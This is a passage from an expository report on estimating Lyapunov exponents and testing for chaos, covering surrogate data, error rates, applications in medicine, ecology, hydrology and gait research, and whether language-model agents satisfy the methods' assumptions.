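Analysts can compare a curve with what the same method gives for series known to contain no chaos, instead of judging the curve by eye. In 1992 James Theiler and colleagues proposed making such series, called surrogate data, from the record itself. Bradley and Kantz describe the usual version, whose null hypothesis is that a stationary linear process driven by Gaussian noise produced the record. In such a process, each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a random number, and the weights never change.

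1. Choose a statistic, such as the error of forecasts based on neighbours, and compute it for the record.
2. Break the record down into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform. Give each wave a random starting point in its cycle, then add the waves up again. This preserves the correlation between values a fixed time apart but destroys any other pattern over time.
3. Replace the smallest value in the new series with the smallest value in the record, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The surrogate then contains the same values as the record, in a different order.
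4. Correct the correlations, which step 3 disturbs, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until both the values and the correlations match closely.
5. Make many surrogates, compute the statistic for each with the same settings, and see where the record falls among them.

When the null hypothesis is true, a record has a 1 in 20 chance of having a lower forecast error than all 19 of its surrogates. An analyst who rejects the hypothesis only in that case will reject a true hypothesis about 5% of the time.

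The logistic map shows what the test can detect. Its successive values have a correlation of exactly zero, so its surrogates are close to independent random numbers. Neighbours predict the next value almost perfectly in the record but not at all in the surrogates, so the test easily rejects the null hypothesis.

The estimated exponent can also serve as the test statistic, but a chaotic series may have a lower exponent than its surrogates rather than a higher one. With 1,000 points and a new neighbour at every step, the estimate is about 0.7 for the logistic map and about 7 for its surrogates. A larger positive exponent is therefore not stronger evidence of chaos, and may only mean that the data are more random.

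Rejecting the null hypothesis of a linear Gaussian process doesn't prove chaos, because many non-chaotic processes also violate it. In common models of financial volatility, for example, each value is a random number whose spread depends on the size of the previous value. No linear Gaussian process behaves like this, so a sensitive test with enough data will reject the null hypothesis. But if the dependence is moderate, two copies of the process that start from different values and receive the same random draws converge, so the exponent is negative.

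Bradley and Kantz highlight what they call the nonstationarity trap. Surrogates are stationary by construction, so a record may differ from them simply because its source changed over time. If an agent writes messages of about 200 tokens in the first half of a log and about 400 in the second, the surrogates mix long and short messages throughout. The test may then reject the null hypothesis because of this drift. Analysing each half separately would help reveal the drift, although shorter records give less stable results.

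Failure to reject a null hypothesis is also weak evidence, because the record may be too short or the statistic may be insensitive to the structure that is present. Surrogates are good for preventing unwarranted claims. For the cobalt intervals, the record and its surrogates gave such similar results that the test couldn't reject some of the null hypotheses, so the positive exponent gave no grounds for calling the radiation chaotic.

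Analysts who can restart an agent can use a simpler control, the runs from identical prompts described above. These runs contain the agent's real randomness, so analysts don't have to assume that it is linear or Gaussian.

### Tests with a verdict

Surrogates test a hypothesis about randomness. The procedure in *Nonparametric Neural Network Estimation of Lyapunov Exponents*, by Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton, tests the sign of the exponent itself. It assumes that each value is a smooth function of the d values before it plus a random shock:

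Xₜ = θ(Xₜ₋₁, …, Xₜ₋d) + uₜ

A neural network estimates θ, and the exponent is calculated from the network's derivatives along the record. Shintani and Linton derive the large-sample distribution of this estimate, which gives them a standard error and lets them test the null hypothesis that the exponent is positive. They reject it in most cases for daily stock returns.

Because the null hypothesis is chaos, rejecting it is evidence of stability, while failing to reject it leaves the question open. Suppose the estimated exponent is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.08. That is 1.25 standard errors below zero, and rejection at the 5% level requires about 1.64. The test therefore doesn't reject chaos, even though the best estimate indicates a stable system.

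A random walk is also a problem for the test because its exponent is zero, on the boundary between the two hypotheses, and because the test assumes stationarity, which a random walk lacks. The test also requires randomness to enter as an added shock, and token sampling doesn't add randomness this way.

The 0–1 test, from *Testing for Chaos in Deterministic Systems with Noise*, needs neither delay vectors nor a fitted model. It measures how the squared displacement of the running total described earlier grows with time, and gives a result near 1 for chaos and near 0 for regular motion. The paper argues that this result is easier to interpret than an exponent, because an analyst who estimates an exponent of 0.01 can't be sure the true value is positive. On the logistic map with measurement noise, the test did much better than a Jacobian-type estimate.

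The theory behind the 0–1 test for chaos assumes unlimited, noise-free data, and with a short record the result can be far from both 0 and 1. The test also doesn't estimate how fast nearby trajectories diverge, so it can't provide a prediction horizon.

Daniel Toker and colleagues combined several of these tools in 2020. Their procedure first uses surrogates to decide whether a record is mostly random. If not, it reduces the noise, checks whether the sampling is too fine, and applies a modified 0–1 test. This order makes sense because the 0–1 test can't screen out randomness by itself. But the result then depends on the surrogate step, which a nonlinear random process may pass.

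### How often the tests are wrong

Some error rates follow from how the methods work. Given a long enough record of independent random numbers, the 0–1 test almost always reports chaos. So does an algorithm that follows nearest neighbours, if the analyst treats any positive exponent as chaos. A surrogate test at the 5% level wrongly rejects its null hypothesis for about 5% of linear Gaussian records, but this rate can't be assumed for nonlinear random processes.

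For other cases, researchers have to run the tests on systems whose nature they know. In a competition published in 1997, the economist William Barnett and colleagues sent ten unidentified simulated series to experts in five tests for nonlinearity or chaos. The series came from chaotic, linear and nonlinear random processes and included short and long records. Because the experts didn't know the right answers, they couldn't adjust their settings to produce them, as researchers can when they test their own methods on the logistic map.

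Shintani and Linton take the outcome as support for the neural-network version of the Jacobian method. The outcome is encouraging, but ten series are too few to establish a low error rate. A method that is wrong 26% of the time would classify all ten correctly about once in 20 attempts.

Even an accurate test can produce many false alarms when chaos is rare. Suppose a test detects 95% of chaotic systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one system in 20 is chaotic, then out of 2,000 systems it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 95, so half of its positive results are false. Nobody knows what share of AI agents would count as chaotic, and a test's accuracy on the logistic map and simulated noise doesn't establish its error rate on agents' logs.

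## How have exponents fared in medicine, ecology and economics?

Researchers in several fields have estimated exponents, or looked for chaos, in systems whose equations nobody knows. Some of this work is decades old, and other researchers have checked it against simulated data, simpler measures or later events.

### Warnings of epileptic seizures

Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues report in *Seizure prediction* that an overwhelming majority of people with epilepsy regard the unpredictability of their seizures as a major problem. In 1990 Leonidas Iasemidis and colleagues estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent from electrodes on the brain's surface, from ten minutes before a seizure to ten minutes after it. The exponent was lowest during the seizure but still positive, which they took as a sign of a chaotic attractor. It also dropped abruptly at the electrodes where the seizure began. The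 usual interpretation, given in the review *Automatic detection and prediction of epileptic EEG signals based on nonlinear dynamics*, is that neurons fire more in step during a seizure, which makes the signal more orderly.

Since these methods give positive exponents even for random numbers, the sign is poor evidence of chaos in the brain. A drop in the estimate could still be a useful warning if it reliably came before seizures. In 2001 Iasemidis's group reported warnings before 91% of 58 seizures in five patients, on average 49 minutes ahead. But they included no recordings from long periods without seizures and gave no rate of false alarms, so the 91% means little. If any alarm in the two hours before a seizure counts as a warning, alarms that go off at random, once an hour on average, will come before 86% of seizures.

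Ying-Cheng Lai and colleagues tested the idea in 2003 on a standard chaotic system and on a recording from one patient. They found that noise and the scatter of exponents estimated over a finite time were two major obstacles to prediction. The lopsided tent map described earlier shows how serious the scatter can be. Over 123 steps, its estimated exponent has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value of 0.50. If a warning system made one such estimate every minute, and the true value fell to 0.40 before a seizure, an alarm set to go off at or below 0.40 would do so for about half of the estimates made before a seizure. It would also go off for about 2% of the ordinary estimates, or roughly 30 false alarms a day. Longer recordings would reduce the scatter but delay the warning.

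Iasemidis, Tsakalis and colleagues (2005) responded with a published comment, and Lai's group replied. The dispute then turned to whether the exponent was worth computing. Frei, Osorio and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison between STLmax and PSD in ECoG analysis*, call short-term exponents "notoriously sensitive" to the analyst's settings and hard to interpret for brain recordings. They compare these exponents with the power spectrum, a well-understood measure of the signal's strength at each frequency. Lai is a co-author, so this criticism isn't independent. Researchers at Oxford had raised a similar doubt about another nonlinear measure in 2003. Using surrogate data, they showed that the measure's drop before and during seizures might only reflect a rise in the signal's variance, which analysts can compute directly.

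An influential 2007 review concluded that there was not enough evidence that any method could predict seizures. A clinical trial of an implanted warning device in 15 patients, published in 2013, was the first to show that prediction is possible. However, the early evidence for predicting seizures with exponents was unsound.

Exponents are still used to detect seizures. The review of nonlinear dynamics and deep learning describes systems that feed exponents to a machine-learning classifier, which learns from labelled recordings. Any number that differs between seizures and normal activity will help the classifier, even if it isn't a true exponent.

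### Rain, rivers and markets

From the late 1980s, a growing number of hydrologists reported chaos in rainfall, river flow and lake storage. Most estimated the dimension of an attractor, since a low dimension would suggest that a simple deterministic rule produced the irregular data. Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes*, reports that these studies typically used one thousand to several thousand values and found dimensions from about ½ to about 10.

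He shows without any calculation that some of these results are implausible. In a 132-year record from Athens, the longest dry spell lasted 130 days. Suppose that a fixed rule determines each day's rainfall from a delay vector of readings ten days apart. If the vector contains only zeros on two successive days, the rule has turned zeros into zeros and must keep doing so, which means that it would never rain in Athens again. To avoid this, the vector must span the whole dry spell, which takes more than 13 readings and implies an attractor of dimension 6 or more. By Eckmann and Ruelle's rule, estimating an exponent would then require well over a million daily readings, and even one million would take about 2,700 years to collect.

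Koutsoyiannis goes further and concludes that rainfall has infinitely many dimensions, which in his terms makes it random. This doesn't quite follow. A rain gauge reads zero on every dry day, whatever the humidity and air pressure, so its readings don't vary smoothly with the state of the atmosphere as Takens's theorem requires. The atmosphere might still be deterministic, but whether or not it is, the rainfall record can't be used to recover its state or estimate an exponent.

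The zeros also help explain the low dimension estimates. Koutsoyiannis generated 10,000 independent random values and set 20% of them to zero. About 4% of all pairs are then exactly equal, so the number of close pairs stops falling as the distance shrinks, and the estimated dimension goes to zero. At slightly larger distances, the same data give dimensions between 0.2 and 1.5 in embeddings of one to five dimensions. An analyst who estimated the dimension at those distances would report a very simple attractor, although the data have no attractor.

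Good forecasts can mislead in the same way. Koutsoyiannis and colleagues used a forecasting method from chaos theory on the monthly flow of the Nile. The method forecast artificial flows from a random model just as well as the historical flows, so its success was not evidence of chaos.

Koutsoyiannis analysed real records of humidity, rainfall and river flow with these problems in mind and found no indication of chaos in any of them. He explains how false findings of chaos can arise but deliberately doesn't name the earlier studies he is referring to, so the paper doesn't establish which of them were wrong.

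Economists noticed some of these problems sooner. According to Gençay and Dechert, William Brock brought Lyapunov exponents into economics in 1986. Two years later, in a paper on whether the business cycle is chaotic, Brock and Chera Sayers noted that the algorithm of Wolf and colleagues is sensitive to noise and to the number of observations. In response, economists developed better estimators, mainly Jacobian methods. These led to Shintani and Linton's test, which rejected chaos in most cases for daily stock returns.

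### Animal populations

In ecology, a better method had the opposite effect. The most recent global survey before 2022 had found chaos in only one of 634 population records. In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) suspected that the methods were at fault, so they measured the methods' error rates before analysing any real population. They simulated 37 chaotic, periodic and random models, generating records about as short and noisy as real ecological ones. They tuned the methods on some models and checked them on others.

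| Method | Chaotic series missed | Other series wrongly called chaotic | Real populations called chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 29% | 4% | 34% |
| Recurrence quantification | 37% | 13% | 41% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% | 51% |
| Rosenstein's divergence curve | 8% | 66% | not used |
| Horizontal visibility | 62% | 10% | not used |
| Toker's combined procedure | 73% | 2% | not used |

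Recurrence quantification measures how a series returns to earlier states, permutation entropy measures how varied its patterns of rises and falls are, and horizontal visibility analyses a network built from the series. Rogers and colleagues dropped every method that was wrong more than half the time on either chaotic or non-chaotic series. This ruled out Rosenstein's method, which classified two thirds of the non-chaotic series as chaotic because it couldn't distinguish separation caused by chaos from separation caused by noise. It also ruled out the combined procedure of Toker and colleagues, described in the previous section, which rarely classified a non-chaotic series as chaotic but missed almost three quarters of the chaotic ones.

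They applied the other three to 172 records from a global database, each with between 30 and 197 observations. The Jacobian method, which they trusted most, classified 34% as chaotic. When they limited it to one past value, the share fell to 9.9%, and with the standard one-variable population models it fell to 6% or less. Quanta Magazine (2022) explains that such models leave out influences such as temperature and other species. If next year's number of hares also depends on the number of lynxes, the effect of the lynxes appears as noise in a model that contains only hares.

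Knowing the error rates, one can also correct the raw result. If a share p of the populations is chaotic, the Jacobian method should flag 71% of those and 4% of the rest. Setting the total equal to 34% gives

p = (0.34 − 0.04) / (0.71 − 0.04) ≈ 0.45

Rogers and colleagues apply this formula to sampling locations. For the 172 individual records, the same correction gives 56% for recurrence quantification and 59% for permutation entropy. After correction, the three methods should agree apart from chance differences, so the gap suggests that the error rates from the simulations don't apply exactly to real populations. If the Jacobian method wrongly flagged 34% of real non-chaotic populations as chaotic, instead of 4%, its result would be no evidence of chaos. Rogers and colleagues warn that nobody can know how well the simulations represent ecological reality.

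They therefore looked for signs of false positives in the real data. Noisier records, judged by a model's prediction error, were no more likely to be classified as chaotic than others. Six of the chaotic classifications came from records with strong trends or nearly linear behaviour, and removing them lowered the share classified as chaotic to 30%. The share rose with record length, to 58% among the 57 records with at least 70 observations. Plankton might explain part of this rise, since about 80% of plankton records were classified as chaotic. But among 30 long non-plankton records, the share was 40%, compared with 22% of all non-plankton records. This pattern would be expected if the chaos were real but hard to detect in short records.

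Exponents also fell with body mass at about the same rate as in laboratory populations, which Rogers and colleagues consider hard to explain as a statistical artefact. But part of the pattern could come from sampling, because their exponents are per month, while ecologists counted some species monthly and others once a year. The same false exponent per observation would be 12 times larger per month in a monthly record than in an annual one.

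All but one of the 34 plankton records came from a single location, so they may largely describe one body of water rather than many separate systems. When Rogers and colleagues counted locations instead of records, 12 of the 57 locations (21%) had mostly chaotic records. In data from three lakes, 47% of 34 series were classified as chaotic, which supported the plankton result.

The ecologist Aaron King, who was not part of the team, told Quanta Magazine that Rogers and colleagues "went looking for [chaos] in a more sensible way", and Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* described their estimate of over 30% as probably conservative. Rogers and colleagues say that an exponent estimated from a short record may be imprecise and reflects local behaviour more than the long-run rate. They therefore rely on its sign, which their simulations suggest can be estimated correctly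 from short records.

### Walking and the risk of falling

Research on walking relies heavily on Rosenstein's method, which produced many false positives in ecology. Researchers attach sensors to a person's trunk, rebuild the state from delay vectors, and compute a divergence curve. They then fit a line to the first step or the first stride (two steps) and call the slope the short-term exponent. A higher value should mean that the walker is less able to damp small disturbances.

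The slope at the start of the curve is a poor estimate of a true exponent, because noise and badly aligned neighbours distort it most there. The slope also depends on how much the person walks. More strides give closer neighbours, which can make the start of the curve steeper, as with the random numbers in the previous section. *Detecting artificially impaired balance in human locomotion* (Wu, Raitor and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses exactly 144 strides for every person and condition.

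Most of this research, however, can use a comparative index instead of a true exponent. A true exponent is a property of the system, so different sound methods should agree on its value, and an analyst can convert it into a prediction horizon. A comparative index only has to rank people, or one person's recordings over time, when everyone uses the same procedure. Adding the same error to every score would make an exponent wrong but wouldn't change the ranking.

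*Direct biomechanical manipulation of human gait stability*, a systematic review, assesses gait measures by four criteria that suit an index and don't require walking to be chaotic. A measure should have a plausible link to falling, predict falls in simple models of walking, respond when experimenters change a person's stability, and correlate with actual falls.

An index also has to be repeatable, which depends on the number of strides. According to *Dynamic Stability Analysis of Progressive Supranuclear Palsy Affected Gait*, estimates are more precise with 150 strides, while with 14 they can be expected to vary by about 30% around the median. Ekizos, Santuz and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Maximum Lyapunov Exponent During Walking and Running* that information on the method's reliability was still scarce.

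More recently, *Effects of metronome walking on long-term attractor divergence and correlation structure* tested 58 older people repeatedly. It reports intraclass correlations, which are close to 1 when differences between people are much larger than differences between repeated tests of the same person. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.94 for short-term divergence and 0.67 to 0.81 for long-term divergence, measured several strides later. For walking speed, which needs only a stopwatch, it was 0.99.

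The long-term version also has poor validity. Bruijn, Meijer and colleagues (2013) reviewed the available measures in *Assessing the stability of human locomotion* and found that evidence from walking models, experiments and observed falls all counted against the long-term exponent, despite its good theoretical rationale. Skipping the distorted start of the curve brings it closer in spirit to the mathematical definition but didn't make it more useful.

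The short-term exponent had looked promising in studies that asked people about past falls, but people misremember falls, and a fall may itself change how someone walks. Bizovska, Svoboda and colleagues (2018), in *Local dynamic stability during gait for predicting falls in elderly people*, avoided both problems by measuring people's gait first and then tracking their falls. They recorded 131 people over 60 walking along a corridor, computed exponents from 150 strides each, and phoned them every two weeks for a year. Over the year, 81 people had no falls, 35 had one and 15 had more than one.

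The short-term exponent for side-to-side trunk movement was higher in repeat fallers than in non-fallers (p = 0.034), but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. A randomly chosen repeat faller had a higher exponent than a randomly chosen non-faller about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The Tinetti test, in which an examiner scores balance and gait, did better, with an equivalent figure of 76%. At the best cut-off, the exponent correctly identified 8 of the 15 repeat fallers and wrongly flagged 12 of the 81 non-fallers.

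Bizovska and colleagues recommend combining the two, because the combination also reached 76%. That is better than the exponent alone but no better than the Tinetti test alone. These figures are rough because there were only 15 repeat fallers, and they may be too high because the cut-offs were chosen and tested on the same people.

Wu and colleagues compared the exponent with simpler measures in ten healthy young adults, who walked on a treadmill normally, with ankle braces, with their eyes covered, and with air jets pushing their legs at unpredictable times. For each impairment, the researchers checked whether a measure rated the person as less stable than in normal walking, so guessing would be right half the time. Variability in step width, variability in step timing, and the predictability of foot placement were right at least 86% of the time, compared with at most 68% for the exponent.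 The comparison somewhat favoured the simpler measures, which used 570 steps, while the exponent used 144 strides, or 288 steps. The impairments were also artificial, and the young participants may not walk like older people at risk of falling.

The gait exponent has lasted longer than the seizure warnings partly because researchers kept the procedure fixed and checked the scores against falls and experiments. Gait tests don't need the exponent's exact value, but this isn't enough to explain the difference, because the seizure warnings also relied only on changes in the estimate. However, a warning system has to make a decision every few minutes, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms, whereas a gait test compares people once. Still, neither the study of falls nor the treadmill experiment gives a clinic much reason to choose the exponent over a balance test or the variability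 of a person's steps.

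## Does a language-model agent meet the conditions the methods assume?

Methods that use a single recording require a deterministic, stationary system that often returns close to earlier states, and measurements that vary smoothly with the system's state. Methods that compare paired runs require less, but the runs must still start very close together. A language-model agent violates most of these conditions. Analysts can correct some of the violations and avoid others by restarting the agent.

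In Farid's notation, each step of text generation appends a sampled token yₙ₊₁ to the state, which is the context sₙ:

sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

A language-model agent is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. It differs from a pendulum or a laser in ways that matter for almost every condition the methods assume.

### Small differences

An exponent describes the growth of infinitesimal differences, but two different prompts differ by at least one character.

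A rounded version of the logistic map shows what this does to an exponent. Suppose an investment agent's share of stocks follows the map from day to day, but the agent writes the share down to two decimal places and works from the written number the next day. Two runs start one hundredth apart:

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
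| Second run | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agent would write shares of 0.301 and 0.304 both as 0.30, which permanently removes the difference between them. It would write shares of 0.304 and 0.306 as numbers a hundredth apart. Once the written numbers differ, the gap grows to the whole range in seven days, at an average rate of 0.66 per day. This rate is close to the unrounded map's 0.69 partly by luck, since the second run is stuck at 0 from day 4. The first run also gets stuck at 0 on day 8, so the two runs are identical from then on. Still, anyone who used one run to forecast the other would have been badly wrong within a week.

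Choosing a token works much like rounding. Under greedy decoding, a small change to the model's internal numbers changes the text only if it changes which token scores highest. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this on a committee of five agents running on an open-weight model, whose internal numbers they could nudge directly. At tokens that were only just ahead of the runner-up, a nudge changed the text within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. At tokens with a wide lead, none of 2,560 nudges changed the text in that span, although the largest were as big as the internal state.

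A black-box analyst can't make such nudges and has to edit the input. If the agent accepts images, the edits can be finer than with text, such as changing one pixel by one brightness level, but they still have a minimum size. Jaca and colleagues could add tiny random amounts to the numbers that represent the prompt, but even they conclude that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust overall estimate of the exponent. The agent therefore doesn't meet the smallness condition, and restarting it doesn't help, because two different text contexts must differ by at least one token.

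### Returning to an earlier state

The context never returns to an earlier value, because each step adds a token. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), which applies control theory to prompting, calls this "shift-and-grow" and contrasts it with physical systems, whose state has a fixed size. *When control meets large language models* (2026) uses the same description.

A single trace therefore contains no true neighbours. An analyst can look only for moments when the recent text was similar, and similar text may come from very different states. For example, a coding agent may report at message 20 that all tests pass, after fixing the first of five bugs, and report the same at message 90, after fixing the last. It moves on to the next bug after message 20 but stops after message 90.

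Farid's experiments with repetition loops show that this matters even when the recent text is exactly the same. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell into a loop for 37 of 40 prompts, repeating a passage of between 4 and 53 tokens. The state still changes during a loop, because each cycle adds another copy of the passage to the context. The narrowest lead of a loop token over its closest rival, measured in the model's scores, typically grew from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 by the twentieth. If the same contexts were sampled at temperature 0.5, the first lead would make the rival about half as likely as the loop token, and the second would make it about 1,400 times less likely. A neighbour search on the recent text would treat the two cycles as the same state. Farid therefore says that claims about loops and attractors in generated text concern only a projection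 of the state onto recent tokens.

A fixed context window solves part of the problem. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) treats the model as having no memory of its own, so the state is the last C tokens, which has a constant size and can recur. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that such a system has a single long-run distribution of states, one of the conditions that the convergence proofs for exponents require. But the larger the window, the more steps the system takes to reach that distribution, and an agent may well finish its task first.

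With a fixed window and greedy decoding, there are finitely many states and each has exactly one successor. The system must therefore eventually repeat itself exactly, as the rounded investment agent did. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts, so we can't infer from this that a run of realistic length will repeat itself.

A system with finitely many states can still give accurate exponents. A computer simulation of the Lorenz system does, because its rounding errors are far smaller than the distances the analyst follows. Tokens are much coarser than this rounding. Exact repeats of a state don't help a neighbour search, because the two copies start at distance zero and stay there.

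Restarts avoid this condition altogether, since the analyst creates the neighbour instead of waiting for one.

### Repeatable runs

Random sampling, the batching of requests and the results of tools can each make two runs from the same context differ.

Analysts who run the model themselves can fix the first two causes. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines that add and multiply numbers so that the order of operations no longer depends on how many requests the server is handling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, incorporates these routines. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so runs are repeatable even above temperature 0. Using the routines causes an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines had reported.

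Even with a shared seed, paired runs don't reliably use the same random draws for the same decisions. Suppose the fiftieth draw always picks the fiftieth token. If one run adds an extra token early on, its fiftieth draw falls one token earlier in the sentence than in the other run, and from the extra token onward the two runs use the same draws for different decisions.

Users of commercial models often can't make even this repair. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting without returning an error. An analyst who asks for temperature 0 may therefore wrongly believe that the runs use greedy decoding. Shimao and colleagues found that committees built on commercial models varied between identical runs even at temperature 0. They treat those reruns as weaker evidence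 of growth from small differences than their runs on a deterministic system.

Tools are harder to control. The analyst can record what a web search returned in one run and supply the same result in the second, but only until the agent searches for something else in the second run. Farid notes that an agent receiving feedback from tools is no longer a closed system. In mechanics, delayed feedback can destabilize an otherwise stable system, and whether this happens in agents is an open question.

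An agent can be repeatable without being stable. In the trials by Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, all 1,280 runs without a nudge reproduced the original text exactly, but nudges at points where the choice was close could redirect the text.

### A system that stays the same

A provider can replace the model behind an agent while the user's program stays the same, because the program may request the model by an alias. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. Providers also withdraw models, and nobody can check a withdrawn model's exponent by measuring it again. OpenAI announced that gpt-5.1-codex would shut down on July 23, 2026, and gpt-5.2-chat-latest on August 10.

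The environment also changes, and so does the agent's situation within a single task. The agent may spend ten messages reading files, fifty editing them and twenty running tests, and then the task ends. This doesn't fit the assumption behind a long-run average, which is that the process settles down and continues.

Restarts mostly solve this, provided that the analyst runs both members of a pair at about the same time and alternates the baseline pairs, which have identical prompts, with the edited pairs. If all the baseline runs take place on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, a model update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the edits. Each run also needs its own copy of the environment, because otherwise the first run may fix a bug that the second is supposed to find. With these precautions, the result describes one version of the agent at one stage of its task.

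### The size of the state

The state contains at least the whole context, so it could have a very large number of dimensions. But the dimension of the attractor, which may be much lower, determines how much data a single recording needs.

Jaca and colleagues studied the last layer of a small reasoning model, where each token has a hidden state of 1,536 numbers, and concluded that the path of these states has a dimension orders of magnitude below 1,536. This doesn't establish that the dimension is low enough for the standard methods. By Eckmann and Ruelle's rule, a record as long as their context window of 3,096 tokens can't give a dimension above about 7 if the smallest neighbourhoods are a tenth of the attractor's size, or above about 23 if they are half its size. Any estimate would therefore have been far below 1,536, whatever the true dimension. The comparison with random vectors, which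 scaled differently, is better evidence that the path has some structure, but it doesn't give a value for D. Jaca and colleagues treat the dimension as an indicator, not a precise estimate.

They also found that the latest token's hidden state doesn't represent the whole state well. Distances between single hidden states were noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning, so they used windows of 16 tokens. They compare language models to delay systems, in which the next step depends on a stretch of the past.

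Part of an agent's state may be hidden from its user. Reasoning models write reasoning text before they answer, and some providers conceal it. Anthropic's *migration guide* explains that these "thinking blocks" can come back with an empty text field. A program that uses tools must still return them complete and unmodified, and the server rejects edited or reordered blocks. An analyst therefore can't read this part of the context or make a small change to it.

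OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 changes how its interface preserves earlier reasoning when a developer edits the beginning of a conversation. Editing an early message is the obvious way to create a paired run, but it may now also affect which hidden reasoning the model keeps, in which case the two runs would differ by more than the edited message.

Other state is stored outside the conversation, and starting a new conversation doesn't clear it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that registers a data-cleaning tool with a preferred date format. Another agent later calls a tool of the same name and gets dates in the wrong format, but the standard log shows only a successful call.

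An analyst who can restart the agent doesn't need enough data to fill the attractor, but each restart must restore the complete state, including files, tool settings and stored memories. On a deterministic setup, two restarts without any edit should produce identical runs, and any difference means that part of the state wasn't restored.

### What the outputs reveal

A smooth and reversible change of coordinates leaves the exponent unchanged, which is why delay vectors can stand in for the state. A projection that discards information can change it. Suppose an agent's state has two parts, tone and plan, which develop independently. With every message, small differences in tone halve and small differences in plan double. The exponent of the whole system is 0.69, but a score that depends only on tone gives −0.69, however many messages are scored.

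Sentence embeddings can discard information in the same way. They can place "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan" close together, although the agent will act very differently on them. The classical stability theorems also assume properties such as differentiability, and Tacheny notes that nobody can verify these for a loop driven by prompts.

Outputs can also exaggerate growth. Suppose two copies of an agent receive different secret numbers at the start and must reveal them in message 10. Their messages are identical until then and differ sharply afterwards. A curve based on the messages would show a sudden separation, even though the difference between the agents' states hasn't grown.

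An experiment by Jones shows that a model's text can look periodic while its underlying state is chaotic. In one of his continuous feedback loops, where a small model receives a blend of all possible tokens instead of a chosen one, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps. The underlying state had an exponent of 0.091 per step, or 0.636 per cycle.

In the same experiment, Jones also made a better measurement by recording the probability of one token, a double line break, once per cycle. Plotting each value against the next gave a single humped curve, much like the logistic map's. A formula fitted to that curve gave an exponent of 0.647 per cycle, within 2% of the true value. Unlike the identity of the top token, the probability varied smoothly with the state, as Takens's theorem requires.

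Token probabilities would therefore be a more promising signal than text. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* treats them as the only black-box view of how the model's internal state changes. But providers often withhold them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support token probabilities, though the user could still get some from GPT-5.1.

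### The choice of distance

The exponent also stays the same under a different distance measure if the old and new distances are within a constant factor of each other. The distances commonly used for text don't always meet this condition. The most common, cosine distance, is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors of length one, it equals half the squared straight-line distance. Squaring a distance doubles the slope of its logarithm, so runs that separate at a rate of 0.05 per message in straight-line distance separate at 0.10 in cosine distance.

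Tacheny sorts loops into those that settle down, those that cycle and those that keep wandering. The sorting uses only the order of similarities, so a rescaling that preserves this order leaves the sorting unchanged, though it can change exponents.

Cosine distance is also bounded, which limits how much growth an analyst can measure. Tacheny points out that even unrelated texts tend to have highly similar raw embeddings, so the usable range is smaller than the formula allows. If unrelated messages are typically 0.3 apart and the smallest edit moves the first reply by 0.05, the distance can grow only sixfold before it saturates. Jaca and colleagues describe saturation in hidden states as generally extremely fast.

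Scores have the same problem. Shimao and colleagues record each committee's preferences over three options as three shares that add up to 1, so two committees can't be more than √2, or about 1.41, apart. If they are 0.05 apart in round 3, the logarithm of the distance can rise by an average of at most 0.20 per round between then and round 20, however unstable the committees are.

Smoothing can even create the appearance of exponential growth. If two runs are identical up to some token and a constant distance of 1 apart afterwards, averaging over the last 16 tokens makes the distance rise from 1/16 to 1 over 15 steps, an average exponential rate of 0.18 per token. The rate is 0.30 with a window of 8 tokens and 0.11 with a window of 32, so it reflects only the window length. Sentence embeddings also combine many tokens, and Jaca and colleagues found that the separation looked noticeably smoother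 in them than in single hidden states, where it came in jumps.

They tried several distance measures and take the broad agreement between them as a sign that the divergence is a property of the model. The agreement is good evidence that the runs separate. But for the same pair of runs, some measures rose gradually and others jumped, so they disagree about the shape of the curve, which an analyst would need to estimate the exponent.

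### Growth rates without the limits

Farid describes the exponent of text generation as unmeasured, but his summary table lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. The two statements are compatible if observing divergence is treated as separate from measuring its exponent. Jaca and colleagues observed runs separating but gave no robust overall rate. Jones computed exponents, but for the continuous loop, which is a different system from one that picks a token at each step.

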